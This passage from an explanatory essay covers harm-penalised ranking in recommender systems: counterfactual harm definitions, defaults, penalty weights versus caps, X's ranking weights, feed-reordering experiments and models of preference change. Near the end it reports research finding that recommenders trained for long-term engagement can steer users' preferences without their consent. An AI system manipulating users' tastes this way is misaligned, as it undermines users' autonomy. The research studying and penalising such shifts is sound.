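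Training a system on feedback that marks down bad outcomes cannot always replace calculating harm. Richens and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no objective based only on the context, the action and the outcome can rule out needless harm in every environment. They construct two environments with identical outcome statistics. Two actions are equally good on average in both, but the more harmful action in one environment is the less harmful action in the other. Such an objective scores the actions the same way in both environments, so it cannot favour the less harmful action in each. The theorem does not establish how often a real system would meet such a pair of environments.

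### One recommendation under three defaults

In the three-post example, suppose the platform has to choose between Post A and Post B for the top of the feed. Post A, the recipe, is worth 0.30 to the user if we ignore its 1% risk. Post B, the extreme-fasting challenge, has a value of 0.50 and a 20% chance of causing a harm of 1. It is worth 0.50 four times out of five and −0.50 otherwise, so its average is also 0.30.

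It could measure harm against a chronological feed, where the recipe is the newest post, against making no recommendation, which is worth 0, or against the present ranking, which sorts by value and already puts the fasting challenge first.

| Default | Expected harm of the fasting challenge | Expected harm of the recipe | Post with the higher V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.16 | 0 | Recipe |
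| No recommendation | 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.10 | 0 | Recipe |
| Present ranking | 0 | 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.16 | Fasting challenge |

If the baseline is the chronological feed, a user whom the challenge hurts ends up at −0.50 instead of 0.30, a loss of 0.80. If the baseline is the present ranking, the challenge causes no harm because it is the default. The recipe then causes harm, because four users in five would have enjoyed the challenge 0.20 more.

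The two posts have the same expected utility, so for any λ above zero, the default determines which one is chosen. The default can matter even without an exact tie. With λ = 1, changing the default to the present ranking would reverse the choice for any recipe worth between 0.20 and 0.38.

Each default has a weakness. If a company measures every update against the previous version of its feed, it never counts the harm that version was already doing. If the default is no recommendation, withholding a post can never count as harm. Suppose a classifier error makes the platform hide Post C, the harmless recovery story worth 0.40, and leave the space empty. The harm is zero measured against no recommendation, but 0.40 measured against a chronological feed that would have shown the story. The chronological default gives some weight to the user's choice of whom to follow, but if the newest post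 were the fasting challenge, recommending it would again count as harmless.

An obvious objection is that the formula cannot measure harm until someone makes a moral choice about the default. Richens and colleagues accept that the formula does not supply the default. They treat it as part of the question, much as a medical trial has to specify what it compares a drug with. If a doctor whose guidelines require Treatment 1 gives a patient nothing, the natural default is Treatment 1, and the doctor's inaction causes expected harm. If a passer-by with no duty of care gives the patient nothing, the default is no treatment, and the harm is zero. These cases are easy because people agree about the duties of doctors and passers-by, but they agree much less about what a platform owes its users. The choice of default therefore remains one of the value judgements behind any harm score.

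### A default level of welfare

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, offer a rival definition that replaces the default action with a default utility. An action harms a person if it leaves them below that level and if choosing it over some alternative caused this outcome instead of a better one. Their example is a diner who leaves no tip. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips, the default utility could include one, so the diner harms the waiter. In European countries where nobody expects a tip, the diner merely fails to benefit the waiter.

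Under this definition, the present ranking can count as harmful. If the default utility is 0, the fasting challenge harms every user it leaves at −0.50, even if the platform has always shown it. Someone still has to set the default, and Beckers and colleagues consider it an advantage that people can express disagreements about harm as disagreements about this number.

Beckers and colleagues also use a more elaborate definition of causation to deal with pre-emption, in which one cause acts before another that would have had the same effect. In a standard example, Batman dies of a heart attack a moment before a cannonball would have killed him. He would have died anyway, so the heart attack does not count as harm under a simple comparison. They instead hold fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill him and ask what would have happened without the heart attack. Feeds can raise the same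 problem, because a user who was not recommended a fasting video might have searched for one a minute later. Richens and colleagues handle such cases by counting only some of the routes by which an action affects a person. Beckers and colleagues object that this lets the modeller pick the routes that give the desired answer.

Richens and colleagues reply with a counterexample of their own. A soldier is drowning, and an officer on the bank could try to rescue him. One sniper will shoot the soldier if the officer tries, and another will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer does not try, and the soldier dies. The rival definition lets one hold fixed that the first sniper did not fire, so the officer's inaction counts as harm even though the soldier would have died either way.

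The companion paper *Quantifying Harm* (2022) gives a numerical measure for the rival definition. As Richens and colleagues restate it, the measure compares each person's outcome with the best alternative for that person. Even Treatment 1 is then harmful, because 16 in every 100 patients die under it and would have survived with Treatment 2. A recommender has an enormous number of alternatives, and one of them would nearly always have suited the user better. Almost any recommendation that left a user below the default level would therefore count as harmful, and checking all the alternatives would be impractical.

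### What experiments can reveal

To calculate how many people an action harms, a platform needs to know how each person would fare under that action and under the alternative, but it can observe only one. A randomised experiment shows only how groups fare under each action. *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (Dawid and Senn, 2023) discusses a treatment under which 49% of patients recover, compared with 21% without it. If everyone who would have recovered untreated also recovers with treatment, it benefits 28% and harms nobody. If the treatment prevents all of those recoveries, it benefits 49% and harms 21%. The trial results are consistent with both possibilities and anything in between.

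Suppose a platform randomly assigns users to a ranked or a chronological feed and finds that 10% of those with the ranked feed feel worse about their bodies, against 8% of those with the chronological feed. This result is consistent with the ranked feed having made anywhere from 2% to 10% of its users feel worse.

Richens and colleagues suggest using the upper bound when the true harm is unknown, which guarantees that the system is at least as harm-averse as its designers intended. In their medical example, however, the upper bound is 20% for both treatments because the recovery rates are the same, so it cannot distinguish the treatment that kills from the one that does not. With λ above 1.5, a doctor who relied on the bound would reject both treatments and leave half the patients to die. To tell the treatments apart, the doctor would need to know something about how they work, such as whether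 the patients who died had allergic reactions.

Researchers can sometimes narrow the bounds by combining an experiment with records of what people chose for themselves. Dawid and Senn work through three sets of such records for the same treatment. The first two put the harm at exactly 0 and exactly 21%, and the third puts it between 0 and 12%. The method requires the people in the experiment and those in the records to be alike, which Dawid and Senn consider highly implausible.

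Another response is to use only criteria that experiments can determine. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) builds on an earlier proof that these are the criteria that add up a separate term for each possible outcome. Such criteria ignore how one person's outcomes under different actions are related. When there are only two actions, such a criterion always recommends the same choice as some ordinary utility function, so it cannot do what the harm penalty was designed to do. With three or more actions, its recommendations can differ from those of any ordinary utility function.

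### Should decisions depend on counterfactual harm?

Some critics think that giving extra weight to counterfactual harm is incoherent. Koch and colleagues discuss an example by Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil, in which someone must play Russian roulette with either a 1/6 or a 1/7 chance of death. Suppose the two outcomes are independent, and the player gives half as much weight to a life saved by choosing the safer gun as to one saved by choosing the deadlier gun. The probability that the player would survive the deadlier gun but die from the safer one is 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42. The probability of the reverse is 6/7 × 1/6 = 6/42, which counts as only 3/42, so under this weighting the player should choose the deadlier gun.

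Koch and colleagues reply that a choice with the same numbers can be reasonable in another setting. A judge might release a defendant even though cash bail would slightly reduce the chance of rearrest, because the judge cares more about avoiding harm by the state than about preventing crime. Koch and colleagues also prove that such preferences satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, as long as they cover what would have happened as well as what did. The proof answers the charge of incoherence, but the bail case is a less persuasive argument for counterfactual criteria, because the judge could reach the same decision with an ordinary utility function that counts detention as a harm.

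Dawid and Senn object on ethical grounds and call the approach "dangerously misguided". Suppose the treatment in their example is known to benefit 49% of patients and harm 21%. If a doctor gives harm three times the weight of benefit (λ = 2), the weighted harm is 0.63, which exceeds the benefit of 0.49. The doctor therefore treats nobody, and 21% of patients recover instead of 49%.

Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, likewise warn that more people will generally die if policy-makers adopt a counterfactual criterion. They add that nobody could check such a policy directly, because patients never find out what would have happened to them otherwise. They also describe an alternative, in which a treatment is harmful if patients with the same known characteristics do worse on average with it than without it, though they say they promote neither approach.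 Neither treatment in the original example is harmful by that standard. A platform could apply the same test to a feed with an ordinary experiment, but the test would miss harm to a minority the platform could not identify in advance.

The objection about lives lost does not apply to the original choice between Treatments 1 and 2, where avoiding harm does not require giving up any recoveries. It applies when λ is high enough that a doctor would give up recoveries to avoid harm. In Dawid and Senn's case, sparing 21 patients in every 100 from harm means that 49 others who would have recovered do not. Someone who thinks that causing a death is much worse than failing to prevent one could accept that loss, but many people would find it too great.

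A feed differs from this case because one user receives thousands of recommendations. If the harms are small, such as a few wasted minutes, the same person can expect other posts to make up for them, so there is less reason to give harm extra weight. But if a post sets off a relapse into an eating disorder, good posts are unlikely to make up for it, however many the user sees.

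## Subtracting harm from the ranking score

The simplest way to make a ranking take account of harm is to subtract it from each post's score:

score = v − λp

Here v is the post's value score, p is its harm probability, and the penalty weight, λ, is the number of units of value the system gives up to avoid one unit of expected harm. Because v excludes harm, λ sets the entire penalty for harm. In harm-penalised utility, the utility already includes harm, so λ sets an additional penalty.

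### How the order changes with the penalty

In the three-post example, the recipe (Post A) scores 0.30 − 0.01λ, the extreme-fasting challenge (Post B) 0.50 − 0.20λ and the recovery story (Post C) 0.40 − 0.05λ. With no penalty (λ = 0), the challenge ranks first, but its score falls fastest as λ rises because it has the highest harm probability.

Two posts swap ranks at the λ where their scores are equal. The recovery story ties with the challenge when 0.40 − 0.05λ = 0.50 − 0.20λ, which gives 0.15λ = 0.10, or λ = 0.67. By the same calculation, the recipe passes the challenge at λ = 0.20/0.19 = 1.05 and the recovery story at λ = 0.10/0.04 = 2.5.

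| λ | A: recipe | B: fasting challenge | C: recovery story | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 | B, C, A |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.35 | C, B, A |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.30 | C, A, B |
| 5 | 0.25 | −0.50 | 0.15 | A, C, B |

At λ = 1, a unit of harm cancels a unit of value, so the score is ordinary expected utility. The challenge still outscores the recipe, but only by 0.01, so λ has to be slightly above 1 for the challenge to rank last.

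Designers who disagree about λ may still end up with the same feed. Every value between 1.05 and 2.5 puts these posts in the same order, so choosing 1.2 or 2.4 makes no difference here. With thousands of candidates, the crossing points lie much closer together, and the exact value matters more.

The classifier's mistake about the recovery story causes the last change in the order. If the classifier gave the story a harm probability of 0.01, the same as the recipe's, the story would rank above the recipe at every λ. A larger penalty magnifies a classifier's errors along with its correct warnings. At λ = 5, this error lowers the story's score by 0.20, half its value.

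The effect of λ also depends on the scales of v and p. If a classifier doubles every harm probability by mistake, λ = 1 has the effect of λ = 2. If engineers retrain the value model and its scores double, they have to double λ to keep the same order. A platform can therefore change how heavily it weighs harm without changing λ.

### Capping harm in a feed of two posts

A designer can instead set a limit on total expected harm and look for the most valuable feed within it. Suppose the feed has room for two of the three posts, and its value and harm are the sums of the posts' values and harms.

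| Pair | Total value | Total expected harm | Chosen under a cap of | Chosen under a penalty of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.06 up to 0.21 | any λ above 1.05 |
| A and B | 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.21 up to 0.25 | no λ |
| B and C | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.25 or more | any λ below 1.05 |

With a cap of 0.06, the system selects the recipe and the recovery story, as it does with any penalty weight above 1.05. A cap of 0.22 excludes the most valuable pair, so the system selects the recipe and the challenge.

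No penalty weight λ selects the recipe and the challenge together, because both would have to outscore the story. The recipe does so only when λ is above 2.5, and the challenge only when λ is below 0.67.

The pair is still a reasonable choice for someone with a limit of 0.22. It is on the Pareto frontier, the set of options for which no alternative offers more value without more harm, or less harm without less value. All three pairs are on the frontier, but using a penalty can select only two of them.

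### The multiplier as a price

The usual mathematical link between caps and penalties is the Lagrange multiplier, named after the eighteenth-century mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange. To maximize value while keeping harm at or below a cap K, one looks for a λ at which the feed that maximizes

total value − λ × (total harm − K)

also meets the cap. K is a fixed number, so it has no effect on which feed wins, and the problem becomes the penalty formula again. The multiplier acts as a price. The system "buys" a risky post only if its extra value is worth more than λ times its extra harm.

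The link between penalties and caps always holds in one direction. The feed with the highest score under a given penalty is also the most valuable feed available under a cap equal to its own harm. Any other feed within that cap would get no larger penalty, so if it had more value, it would have scored higher.

The converse can fail. On a graph with harm on the horizontal axis and value on the vertical axis, the straight segment from the recipe and story, at (0.06, 0.70), to the challenge and story, at (0.25, 0.90), passes through a value of about 0.86 at a harm of 0.21. The recipe and challenge have that harm but a value of only 0.80, so they lie below the segment even though they are on the frontier. Maximizing value minus λ times harm means moving a line of slope λ upwards until it touches only the last point or points. A point below a segment joining two others is never among the last,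 so no λ selects the recipe and challenge. Similarly, no user could reach the recovery story in Dean and colleagues' model because it lay inside the convex hull.

If the cap applies to average harm over many feeds, a platform can fill the dent by mixing feeds. It could show the challenge and the story 84% of the time and the recipe and the story 16% of the time. Average harm would then be just under 0.22 and average value about 0.87, better than the 0.80 that the recipe and challenge offer. The weight on harm also has an exact meaning in this setting. It is the average value gained per unit of extra harm allowed, which is 1.05 here because raising the cap from 0.22 to 0.23 adds about 0.0105 to average value. But if the cap is meant to protect each user, mixing doesn't solve the problem, because 84% of the feeds would have an expected harm of 0.25, which is over the limit.

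The gap matters less in long feeds. If some feed of the required length meets the cap, a well-chosen penalty, with ties broken in favour of the safer post, loses at most the difference in value between two posts. That loss is large in a feed of two posts but small in a feed of several hundred.

A bigger practical difference appears when the supply of posts changes. Suppose λ is 1.1, so the feed contains the recipe and the recovery story, with an expected harm of 0.06. Then a celebrity posts a fasting video, Post D, with a value of 0.70 and a harm probability of 0.30. Its score is 0.37, the highest of the four, so the feed becomes the video and the story. Expected harm rises almost sixfold, to 0.35, even though the designer has changed nothing.

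A cap of 0.06 would have kept the video out. With a penalty, the designer would have to raise λ to about 1.38 to get the same result. Economists draw the same contrast in pollution policy, where a tax fixes the price of polluting and lets the quantity vary, and a quota does the opposite.

### X's weights

X's ranking formula also subtracts penalties from rewards, but it bases the penalties on the viewer's expected reaction. The company published the weights in use on 13 August 2026. Pensler reports in *Auf GitHub* that Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, wanted outsiders to audit and criticise the code.

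*Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), an article on the Russian site SecurityLab, reports that the published weight is 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and 20, the largest reward, for copying the post's link to share it. The weight is −31.2 for blocking the author, −43.2 for tapping "not interested", −58.8 for muting the author and −234 for reporting the post.

The table applies six of these weights to the fasting challenge for two viewers, one who likes diet posts and one who is tired of them. The probabilities are invented, and the real formula has many more terms. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's walk through the code, counts about sixty predictions for each post.

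| Action | Weight | Keen viewer: probability | Contribution | Weary viewer: probability | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.0500 | 1% | 0.0050 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 0.0500 | 1% | 0.0500 |
| Block | −31.2 | 0.01% | −0.0031 | 0.05% | −0.0156 |
| Not interested | −43.2 | 0.05% | −0.0216 | 0.5% | −0.2160 |
| Mute | −58.8 | 0.01% | −0.0059 | 0.05% | −0.0294 |
| Report | −234 | 0.005% | −0.0117 | 0.02% | −0.0468 |
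| **Score** | | | **0.0577** | | **−0.2528** |

The same post scores well for the first viewer and very badly for the second, weary viewer. Most of the difference comes from the "not interested" button. The second viewer has only a one-in-200 chance of tapping it, but that chance lowers the score by about four times as much as likes and replies raise it.

A negative total does not remove the post. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the software maps negative scores to a narrow band just above zero, which keeps those posts in order but ranks them below all the others. This also prevents X from raising a negative score, such as −0.25, when it multiplies the scores of strangers' posts by 0.75.

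### Why one report does not cancel 468 likes

The formula multiplies each weight by the probability that one particular viewer will take the corresponding action, not by the number of likes or reports the post has received. Soon after the release, people divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Antipov writes that X's developers added an explanation to the code on 14 August to correct this.

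Reports are on average more than a thousand times rarer than likes, so their weight has to be large to affect the score noticeably. If a report were exactly a thousand times less likely than a like, the report term would subtract 468/1,000, or 47%, of what the like term adds. For the keen viewer in the table, a report is 2,000 times less likely than a like, so the report term subtracts 23%.

A small change in the predicted probability of a rare event can greatly change the score. If the keen viewer's chance of reporting the post rose from 0.005% to 0.03%, with everything else unchanged, the score would fall to about zero. A classifier has few examples to learn the difference from, because almost nobody reports anything.

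Real reports do influence later predictions. According to Antipov, comments in X's code describe an effect beyond the viewer concerned, mainly on recommendations to people who behave similarly, although Social Media Today wrote that a penalty applies only to that viewer. X also counts a negative reaction for ranking only if the post appeared in the person's home feed. If members of a group chat all open a link to a post and report it, their reports should not affect its ranking in the same way as reports from the home feed. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* adds that coordinated reports might still affect moderation or other systems outside the formula.

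### From Twitter's formula to the current one

Twitter first published its weights in 2023. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists −74 for negative feedback and −369 for a report. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute that no major platform had published such a formula before. He also pointed out that the weights were not in the released code. Twitter had to publish them separately because it adjusted them so often.

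X still adjusts these weights often. Peter Mick, an X user who reads each release with the help of Anthropic's Claude, reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the weight of a like had risen to 0.708 by early December 2026. He also reports that the weight of "not interested" had gone from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in four steps, while the weights of block, mute and report had stayed the same.

| | Twitter, 2023 | X, August 2026 | X, December 2026 |
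|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Not interested | −74 (all negative feedback) | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Report | −369 | −234 | −234 |
| Report weight as a multiple of the like weight | 738 | 468 | 331 |

Only the relative sizes of the weights affect the order of a feed, so changes in individual weights can mislead. The penalty for "not interested" grew by 29% between August and December, but the like weight grew by 42%, so the penalty fell from 86 times a like to 79 times. X did not change the report weight, so a report also counts for less relative to a like than it did in August. Comparisons with 2023 are even rougher because the models that supply the probabilities have also changed.

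Narayanan approved of two features of the 2023 formula. It gave negative feedback a high weight, so people could improve their feeds by marking what they did not want. It also appeared to leave out how long someone would pause over a post, and he thought rewarding pauses would promote trashy content that people can't help staring at. The current formula does reward pauses. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports a weight of 0.004 for each predicted second of viewing. By the reported weights, 25 predicted seconds add as much to the score as a 20% predicted chance of a like, but the real contribution depends on how the model scales its predictions.

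It is also impossible to predict a post's audience from its score alone. In 2023, Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four, and Narayanan warned that their reach might have grown by a smaller or larger factor. Similarly, a post whose score is halved as a penalty may lose nearly all its viewers or hardly any, depending on what it competes with.

### A penalty for what the viewer would reject

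X's negative weights lower a post's score for a particular viewer who is likely to reject it. In the three-post example, they correct the value score, v, and have no direct connection with the harm probability, p. They are easy to defend on grounds of autonomy because they depend on each viewer's own likely reactions, so nobody at X has to decide whether fasting videos are bad for people. The weary viewer sees fewer fasting posts, while the keen viewer keeps seeing them.

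For the same reason, the weights do not protect people from harmful content they welcome. If the keen viewer were developing an eating disorder, they would probably be more likely to like the post and less likely to report it, so its score would rise even as it became more dangerous to them.

This approach handles harm to other people even less well. Those who agree with a post attacking a minority seldom report it, so the formula is unlikely to keep it from them. Members of the minority might report it, but their reports mainly affect what people like them see. If they came across the post through a link, their reports count for less in the ranking or not at all. Discounting those reports limits the effect of organised mass reporting, but it also weakens complaints from the people a post targets. X relies on separate visibility rules for hateful and violent posts.

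The formula is imperfect even as a guide to taste, because it gives an angry reply the same credit as a friendly one. Each percentage point of reply probability adds 0.05 to the score, enough to cancel a 0.12% chance of "not interested". Someone who argues with posts they hate can therefore keep receiving them, as Epstein and colleagues suspected. For original posts by people who follow each other, *A Like Is Worth 0.5* found that X raises the reply weight from 5 to 20, a smaller increase than the fifteenfold one Bier's public description suggested.

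X has started to consider the post as well as the viewer. According to Mick, its Grok model now labels posts that push people to reply, and X says these posts get no credit for predicted replies. Mick could not confirm that this rule is active, because one switch is missing from the public code. The code also contains a 70% cut, currently off, for strangers' posts with unusually many reposts per like or link clicks. Both measures target posts that game the formula, which overlap only partly with posts that hurt someone.

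### What harm-based ranking costs in engagement

Platforms worry that subtracting harm from the ranking score will reduce the time people spend on them, since harmful posts may hold people's attention. Researchers have tested the idea without the platforms' cooperation, using browser extensions that reorder feeds before participants see them.

The largest of these tests, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), ran on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US presidential election. It randomly assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives. One alternative scored each post by taking its average score for "bridging" qualities, such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, and subtracting its average score for insults, attacks on identity, moral outrage and similar traits. This is the formula v − λp with λ = 1 and a bridging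 score in place of v. A second alternative used the bridging score alone. The other three added news or replaced some political posts with others.

With all five taken together, active use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 minutes on X. Hostility between party supporters fell slightly, by about 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other narrowed by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale.

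On X, the changed feeds were less divisive and also held people for longer. The platform's own ranking was therefore not on the Pareto frontier between reducing divisiveness and increasing active time, and X could have made its feed that much less divisive without losing active time. On Facebook and Reddit, the changed feeds slightly reduced active time.

These figures are only indirect evidence about harm penalties, because they pool five rankings and only one of them subtracted harmful traits. When the researchers analysed the rankings separately, that one and the one that added news each reduced polarization by a statistically significant amount. The ranking that used the bridging score alone did not. This may mean that the subtraction helped, but a significant result for one group and not for another does not prove a difference between them. The extension also worked only on desktop computers,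 so the study could not show what would happen if a platform changed its phone app too.

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested a harm-based demotion on its own. A language model checked political posts on X for eight features, including partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices. If a post had at least four, a browser extension moved it far down the feed. Such posts had made up about 11% of what participants saw. This part of the ten-day experiment had 727 participants, including a control group, and the demotion cut exposure to these posts by 91%.

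After a week of the changed feed, people felt 2.1 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale. They also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but not in the final survey. The researchers found no statistically significant change in visits, likes, reposts, replies or time spent.

That does not establish that the demotion had no effect on engagement. People liked 4.15% of posts with the demotion and 4.96% without it, a drop of 16%, and reposted 0.46% against 0.74%, a drop of 38%. These drops could be chance, but a platform would care about losses that size, and the experiment was too small to rule them out. Piccardi and colleagues acknowledge that a larger study might detect an effect, though they expect it to be small. They have some reason to expect this, because the hostile posts attracted no more engagement than milder political ones. Replacing one political post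 with another may therefore reduce engagement only slightly, though replacing political posts with other content could reduce it more.

About three-quarters of the participants in Piccardi and colleagues' study noticed no effect on their experience of X, which helps explain why engagement held up. The participants had agreed to take part, but if a platform did the same thing without asking its users, most of them would not notice and so would not know to object.

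Engagement is also a poor measure of value. In the six-month experiment, people spent more time on X under the new rankings, but they reported slightly fewer positive experiences on the platforms and more negative ones. A designer who wants to know how much v people give up for less harm therefore has to ask them about their experiences as well as measure the time they spend.

Falling engagement can even look like success. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), a large experiment, breaks the number of toxic posts a person shares into three factors:

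toxic shares = posts viewed × shares per view × proportion of shares that are toxic

Suppose someone views 100 posts and shares 10% of them, and 20% of those shares are toxic, for a total of two toxic shares. If a new feed leads this person to view only 70 posts and still share 10% of them, but the toxic proportion falls to 18%, toxic shares drop to 1.26. Most of that drop comes from viewing less. In the experiment, too, the fall in views contributed more to the drop in toxic shares than the fall in the probability of sharing toxic content. A platform that tracked only toxic shares would have credited its new ranking with improving people's behaviour when many of them were mainly using the service less.

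## Penalties when recommendations change what users want

The penalty formula treats the user's tastes as fixed. But someone who watches diet videos for a month may come to want more of them, and may look for them elsewhere. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2024) studies a harm penalty under these conditions.

### Harm that happens elsewhere

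The model assumes that moderation works perfectly, so the platform recommends only harmless items. At each step it shows the user up to k of them. The user either clicks on one or ignores them all and picks something from everything available on or off the platform, which includes harmful items. Each item has a score for its appeal to this user. If S is the total score of the recommended items, then:

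click probability = S / (S + c)

harm probability = (1 − click probability) × harmful share

The constant c sets how readily the user looks elsewhere, and the harmful share is the harmful items' part of the total score of all items. The platform maximizes:

click probability − λ × harm probability

Chee and colleagues' first theorem is that if tastes are fixed, plain top-k ranking, which shows the k items with the highest scores, is optimal for every λ. The proof takes one line of algebra. Substituting the harm probability into the objective gives:

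click probability × (1 + λ × harmful share) − λ × harmful share

While tastes stay fixed, recommendations cannot change the harmful share, so the feed with the most clicks always scores highest. In the three-post example, λ changed the order because some posts were more harmful than others. Here the recommended items are all harmless, and the platform can reduce harm only by keeping the user from looking elsewhere.

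In an example with invented numbers, a user's profile is a single number, u, which is positive for a taste for dieting and negative for a taste for running. The platform can recommend a moderate diet video, at position 1, or a running video, at −1. An extreme-fasting challenge, also at 1, is available only elsewhere. An item at position v has a score of e^(vu), so its appeal grows as the user's profile moves towards it.

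Suppose u is 0.1 and c is 0.25. The diet video then has a click probability of 0.816. The fasting challenge has 35.5% of the total score, so the harm probability is 0.184 × 0.355 = 0.065. If the platform recommends the running video instead, the click probability is 0.784 and the harm probability is 0.077. The diet video has a higher click probability and a lower harm probability, so the running video could not be the better choice at any value of λ.

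A company that adds a harm penalty but treats its users' tastes as fixed may therefore just be maximizing clicks. This conclusion depends on perfect moderation. If harmful posts remain among the candidates, the penalty can still push them down the feed.

### Tastes that follow consumption

Chee and colleagues then let each item the user consumes pull the profile towards it:

new profile = β × inherent profile + α × item consumed + (1 − α − β) × current profile

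The inherent profile is the user's lasting predisposition. The number α sets how strongly an item shifts the user's current profile, and β sets how strongly the predisposition pulls it back. If α is 0.5, β is 0.15, and a user's inherent and current profiles are both 0.1, watching the diet video moves the current profile to 0.015 + 0.5 + 0.035 = 0.55.

If the platform keeps the same policy, the average profile can settle where these pulls balance. At this stationary profile, the user's tastes lead them to consume a mix of items that keeps those tastes the same. To find it, one guesses a profile, works out what the user would consume, calculates the resulting profile, and repeats.

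Chee and colleagues prove that this process leads to a single answer if the numbers in the item profiles are small enough. They write that rescaling the profiles can always meet this condition, but rescaling also changes the model by weakening each item's influence on the user. In their experiments, the calculation converged whether or not the condition held.

The table compares the two recommendations before and after the user's tastes adjust.

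| Recommendation | Clicks, fixed tastes | Harm, fixed tastes | Stationary profile | Clicks, settled tastes | Harm, settled tastes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diet video | 0.816 | 0.065 | 0.78 | 0.897 | 0.047 |
| Running video | 0.784 | 0.077 | −0.69 | 0.888 | 0.019 |

Once the user's tastes have settled, the running video gets almost as many clicks as the fasting challenge and leads to less than half the harm, because the user has lost much of their interest in the challenge. The running video has the higher objective value for any λ above about 0.3.

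The platform could look for the best policy by alternating optimisation. It finds the best recommendation for the user's present profile, works out the stationary profile that recommendation leads to, and repeats the process from there. In the example, the platform first picks the diet video, which leads to a profile of 0.78. The diet video is also the best choice for that profile, so the process stops. By the first theorem, each step is plain top-k ranking, so λ has no effect on the outcome.

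Chee and colleagues prove that alternating optimisation can be arbitrarily bad, as measured by the objective. Their proof uses a similar set of three items, in which two harmless items are almost equally appealing but the slightly more appealing one resembles a harmful item. Alternating optimisation chooses that harmless item, and the resulting loss grows with λ, from about 0.02 at λ = 1 to about 2.8 at λ = 100. The extra probability of harm, however, can never exceed 1.

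Their replacement is a gradient method, which calculates how a small change in the recommendations affects the objective, both immediately and through the stationary profile. The stationary profile has no formula, but the balance condition determines how it responds. Suppose a change in recommendations first moves the profile by 0.01, and each shift in taste changes consumption enough to cause a further shift half as large. The profile then moves by a total of 0.01 / (1 − 0.5) = 0.02.

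The method repeatedly adjusts the recommendations in whichever direction improves the objective. It can stop at a policy that beats only similar ones, so the researchers ran it from nine starting points for each user and kept the best result.

### A test with film ratings

Chee and colleagues tested the method on MovieLens data in five genres, with 100 users and the 100 most-rated films in each. A film counted as harmful if IMDb's parental guide rated it "Severe" for sex, violence, profanity, drugs or frightening scenes. The simulated platform recommended one film at a time, and λ was 100, so lowering the probability of harm by 0.01 counted as much as raising the probability of a click from 0 to 1.

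The science-fiction results, averaged over users, were as follows.

| Policy | Click probability | Harm probability | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient method | 0.812 | 0.037 | −2.925 |
| Best for fixed tastes | 0.749 | 0.054 | −4.618 |
| Alternating optimisation | 0.742 | 0.055 | −4.772 |
| Random recommendations | 0.385 | 0.129 | −12.485 |

The gradient method produced more clicks and less harm than the fixed-taste policy in all five genres. In fantasy, alternating optimisation got slightly more clicks than the gradient method (0.662 against 0.649) with the same harm to three decimal places, although Chee and colleagues write that the gradient method beat every competitor on both measures.

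The penalty seems to have contributed little. Varying λ barely changed clicks or harm, and the gradient method did well on harm even with no penalty. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from anticipating how tastes would change. A film that draws users away from harmful films also makes them more likely to click on the next recommendation, so a platform that maximized long-run clicks could get much of the same benefit.

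In this semi-synthetic test, the starting tastes came from real ratings, but the model generated every click and every change of taste. Chee and colleagues explain that existing records cannot show how people would have reacted to films they never saw. The same model chose and graded the recommendations, so the test cannot show whether real tastes change in this way or how fast. Someone who tires of running videos, for example, would move in the opposite direction.

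Other choices limit what can be concluded from the results. The researchers set c separately for each genre so that there would be substantial harm to reduce. The starting profiles predicted ratings with a typical error of 1.4 to 1.9 stars. A film with severe profanity may also do an adult no harm at all. *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (2025) offers data for tests with a more personal measure, which counts exposure to sensitive content as harm when the user doesn't want it.

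### Penalising changes in preference

The gradient method reduces harm by changing what people want. In the small example, it would turn a user with a slight taste for diet videos into a fan of running. Many people would welcome that change, but the platform has not asked users whether they want it, and it could use the same method to steer them towards whatever is cheapest to supply.

Such steering can also happen without anyone planning it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, point out that some tastes are easier to satisfy than others. Training a recommender to maximize long-term engagement rewards it for moving users towards those tastes.

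The researchers first train a model on records of what a platform showed people and what those people chose, so that it estimates each person's preferences and how they change. Before a new recommender is deployed, they use the model to simulate how the same people's preferences would change under it. They then compare these predicted changes with changes they consider safe.

Carroll and colleagues propose two such standards. One is the user's initial preferences, so any change counts as a departure. The other is how the user's preferences would have developed if the recommender had picked items at random, which they use as a stand-in for natural change. The distance from either standard is the value of the chosen items under the user's present preferences minus their value under the standard's preferences. For example, the distance from the initial preferences is large if the user now loves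 the chosen videos but would have disliked them at the start.

Subtracting a third of each distance from present engagement leaves an equal mix of three evaluations:

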